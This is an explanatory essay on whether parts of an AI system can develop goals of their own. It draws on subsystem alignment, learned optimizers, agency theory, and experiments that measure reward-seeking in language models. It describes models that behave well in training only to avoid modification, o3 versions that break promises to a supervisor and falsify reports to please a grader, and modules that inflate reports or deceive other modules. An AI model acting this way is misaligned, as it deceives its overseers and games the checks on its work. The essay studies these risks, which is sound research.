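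## Can a module develop goals of its own?

Separate weights protect a judge from another role's training, but they don't guarantee that the judge learns only the aim its designers intended. In *Subsystem Alignment*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018) argued that an agent made of parts may face adversaries inside itself as well as outside.

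### Adversaries inside an agent

Demski and Garrabrant begin with a deliberately crude design in which one part of an agent is built only to form accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may score higher by giving the first part false beliefs than by changing the world. For example, if a delivery robot's planner earns points whenever the perception module reports a parcel on a doorstep, the planner could learn to drive up to a poster of a parcel on a doorstep. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful.

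Engineers have good reason to give modules their own aims, since splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. But a sub-agent that only builds stairs may ignore the rest of the house. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent proposes plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money.

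If a house-building system gave a sub-agent its whole goal, their goals would not conflict, but the sub-agent's task would be as large as the system's. The designer therefore needs to give the sub-agent a limited goal that still refers to the larger one. It is hard to reward a sub-agent for doing something without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that it has done it.

Demski and Garrabrant thought people might solve this problem for parts they design themselves, but worried more about parts that nobody designed. Training is a search through a vast number of possible programs, and a program that scores well may itself work by searching for ways to reach some objective. Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and called such a program a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

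A learned optimizer's objective only has to produce good results in training. If training rewards a program for making pizza, the program may learn the objective of kneading dough instead. Kneading dough helps it make pizza until someone supplies ready-made bases. A more capable program might recognise that it is in training and score well only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own objective once training ends.

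Testing can't fully rule out that a module has developed goals of its own. The MIRI essay describes programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print a 0 only after a long run of 1s, and the longest such run for programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. So no practical number of 1s can prove that an arbitrary program is safe. This is a worst-case argument, though, and most programs that print a million 1s are probably harmless.

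A single large network can also contain a learned optimizer, so none of this requires a modular system. Splitting the network into modules adds more training searches, but each search can be smaller. A small controller that only turns routes into wheel speeds has little room for a learned optimizer with its own objective, whereas a language model used as the planner has plenty.

### Do parts need long-term goals?

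In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument assumes each part optimises for the long term. When he writes a blog post, he said, he aims only at a good post and hardly thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or shorten every sentence as much as possible. A part could similarly pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only ordinary strategies.

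Garrabrant gave a partial answer when another reader asked how a belief-forming part could be too strong. He said that in the extreme case, the part could distort its beliefs to gain control of the agent and then destroy everything surprising, because an empty world is easy to predict. But he called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to fall under the control of a part that faithfully pursued its programmed goal.

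That concedes much of Shah's point about parts with designed goals. It doesn't resolve the question for learned optimizers, because designers can set a time limit on a subgoal they wrote but not on an objective they don't know exists. Limiting the module's actions would still help.

### Modules as a way to avoid building an agent

Some researchers expect modules to make AI systems less like agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could be built as comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, with some developing new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, without any one of them having a broad goal.

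We can divide agency into four ingredients: goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. A person has all four, but a system can get them from different sources. A route planner can tell a driver how to reach the airport without having any goal of its own. Similarly, if the delivery robot's planner only answers questions about routes, and another part decides where to go, the planner has the ability to plan but no goals.

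Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous reader of Demski and Garrabrant's post, gave the example of one of his own machine learning models, which only chose which items to show a user. He argued that even if a superhuman intelligence replaced the model, not much could go wrong as long as its only output was still that choice. David Manheim replied that a part that can't receive the full objective has the wrong goal, however clever it is.

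A narrow output limits the damage a module can do with a wrong goal, but the goal stays wrong. Some outputs also carry more information than they appear to. In CycleGAN, one network seemed to pass only maps to the other, but the maps also contained hidden information about the photographs they were made from. An orchestrator that writes instructions in ordinary language has a much wider output than that.

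Bounded parts may also perform slightly worse than parts that have adapted to one another, as happened with the robot arms that planned with images, so developers who want the best score will often choose joint training. Joint training also allowed role drift, so the separation meant to keep desires out of a planner may not last.

### Theories of agents made of agents

These arguments would be easier to judge with a theory of when a collection of parts counts as one agent. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* argues that we lack a good mathematical version. Kulveit counts something as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is a short and useful way to predict its behavior. By that standard, a company can be an agent, and so can each of its employees.

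Kulveit wants the same kind of mathematical object to describe both levels. It should allow the levels to have different beliefs and to have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explained why existing theories don't meet these requirements. Game theory describes agents on the same level. Social choice theory combines individual preferences but typically produces something that isn't an agent, such as a contract. Markets let influence run in both directions, but traders can interact only by buying and selling.

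Kulveit's test case is a cult. Its members sincerely approve of what they do, so comparing their goals with the cult's would show no conflict, yet they seem to have lost something to it. The same comparison would miss a module that training had reshaped to serve another module. Kulveit said in the interview that his group was trying to invent the theory but had not yet succeeded.

A reader of Kulveit's post sketched a simple test in which a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each flip a coin to choose heads or tails. Each flip can show intent, because a player may believe that the opponent would anticipate any fixed choice. But the pair of flips shows no collective intent, because a single agent controlling both players would have no opponent to outguess and could do at least as well with a fixed pair of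 choices.

In his 2025 research proposal on coalitional agency, Richard Ngo treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete. He suggests that the coalition might form its beliefs through a prediction market, choose its actions by auction and settle its values by vote, so that subagents gain little by misreporting what they know or want. He conjectures that ideal bargainers would often agree on something like this arrangement, but this remains unproven. One objection is that strong optimisation would turn the subagents into components serving a single goal, as the organisms in a Portuguese man o' war serve the colony.

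Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, formalised a smaller part of the idea. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. An outcome is worth the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, so the agent favours whatever it expects. A group combines its members' probabilities by multiplying them:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

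The weights β sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is equivalent to adding the agents' weighted values for each outcome and turning the totals into probabilities, so it closely resembles an arbitrator that adds Q-values.

Suppose two modules both rate the canal path highly, but each has a different second choice, which the other rates very low. The table compares two ways to combine the modules with equal weights. Each score is the average value a module assigns to the outcomes.

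| | Canal path | High Street | Park | Each module's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery module alone | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
| Battery module alone | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | −0.62 |
| Probabilities averaged | 70% | 15% | 15% | −1.47 |
| Probabilities multiplied | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% | −0.53 |

Averaging leaves both modules worse off than if each acted alone. Multiplying benefits both, because it almost eliminates any route that either one strongly dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without harming another, and that the same is true of multiplying when two different agents have only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can help every member, though for some groups no choice of weights does.

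The theory describes when a given set of subagents would benefit from combining. It doesn't explain how to find subagents in a trained network or whether training creates them, and it doesn't cover lying or bargaining. An engineer therefore can't use it to determine whether a particular module has developed a goal.

### How to tell a goal from a habit

A more practical approach is to change the module's reward, replace its partners or move it to a new environment, and see what stays the same. If the module keeps working towards a result after engineers remove the reward for it, that result may be the module's own goal.

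Persistence alone is weak evidence, because training can spread a trait that it doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta \bar t = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, t)}{\bar w}$$

Here t is 1 for behaviour with the trait and 0 for behaviour without it, and w is the factor by which training multiplies how often the behaviour occurs. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far t and w rise and fall together. In the paper's simulation, the reward depended on each action's hidden quality. The researchers gave actions a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

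Suppose half of the battery module's behaviour involves inflated reports, and this half earns more reward. Training multiplies its frequency by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average multiplier, w, is 1, so the share of inflated reports rises from 50% to 60%. If inflation later stops affecting the reward, the covariance falls to zero, and the share stays at 60% only because nothing has trained the habit away.

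A goal should also lead to new behaviour when the old behaviour stops working. If engineers replace the arbitrator with one that ignores the size of the battery module's reports, a module acting out of habit will keep sending large numbers. A module whose goal is control may find another way to get it, such as draining the battery so that the robot has to charge. The engineers would also have to check that the new method doesn't earn local reward.

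### Models that learned to please their grader

The closest experiments concern whole language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model can look identical to one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

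The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example.

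In the main honesty test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

$$R(\text{grader wants completion}) - R(\text{grader wants honesty})$$

R is the share of runs in which the model breaks its promise. The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

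| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was also far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences in a second test, which gave it a reason to falsify reports. Fourteen coding tests used harmless matters of style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average, later versions more often followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or the leadership, or even with fictional EU laws. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so better memory for the documents doesn't fully explain the rise. The rise was also uneven, with mixed evidence in two of the four main coding tests.

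To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

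Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed less. In a separate set of tests, the early and late versions of o3 both wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of runs.

These results partly pass the persistence test. When the grader's supposed preference changed, the late model's behaviour followed, although no training had rewarded the new behaviour. An aim of pleasing the grader would produce that pattern, but a fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would not.

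However, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader but did not remove the grader. The experiment therefore can't show what the model would pursue without one, or whether it values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Every reward also encourages pleasing the grader, even if no designer intended it, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the strangest possibility, a goal that no reward supports.

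### Why such an aim might spread

Reward-seeking has an advantage over other strategies because it can work in many tasks. As a simplified model, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any strategy that succeeds in it. At the start, the odds are 1 to 100 for a trick that works in only one task and 1 to 10,000 for reasoning about the grader, a form of reward-seeking that works in every task. After 20 rounds on a single task, both odds have doubled 20 times, so the trick's are still a hundred times higher. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 different tasks, each with its own trick, each trick's odds double only once, while the odds of reasoning about the grader rise about a millionfold, to roughly 100 to 1.

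*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model in which enough extra variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out rarer. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues give a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and the framework is meant to test them with measurements. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

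Neither of these works nor the o3 experiment involved training separate modules. If the toy model's prediction about variety also holds for modules, a module that learns one narrow job from scratch should be less likely than a general model to become a reward-seeker, and more likely to pick up narrow tricks. A wheel controller probably can't represent its grader.

Modules in language-model systems are different, because most begin as copies of a general model. If that model already aims to please graders, its copies may keep that aim, whatever their local rewards are. Freezing a module would prevent it from developing new aims but preserve any it already had.

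A module's grader may also be another module, like the Judge that scored translations of planning problems. A reward-seeking module would then try to get high scores from a module that it works alongside and may be able to influence. Demski and Garrabrant described this problem, in which a part learns to convince the wider system instead of doing its job.

Researchers could apply the same method to a single module. They could train two copies of the Decomposer that planted answers in its questions, using opposite sets of documents. One set would describe a grader that rewards planted answers and designers who want placeholders, and the other would reverse the two. With the Solver frozen, any difference between the copies would come from the Decomposer. The researchers could then substitute a Solver strong enough not to need planted answers. If both copies kept planting them at the same rate,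 the behaviour would look like a habit left over from training. If each copy did whatever it believed the grader rewarded, even when that lowered the system's score, the Decomposer would be putting the grader's approval ahead of the system's performance.
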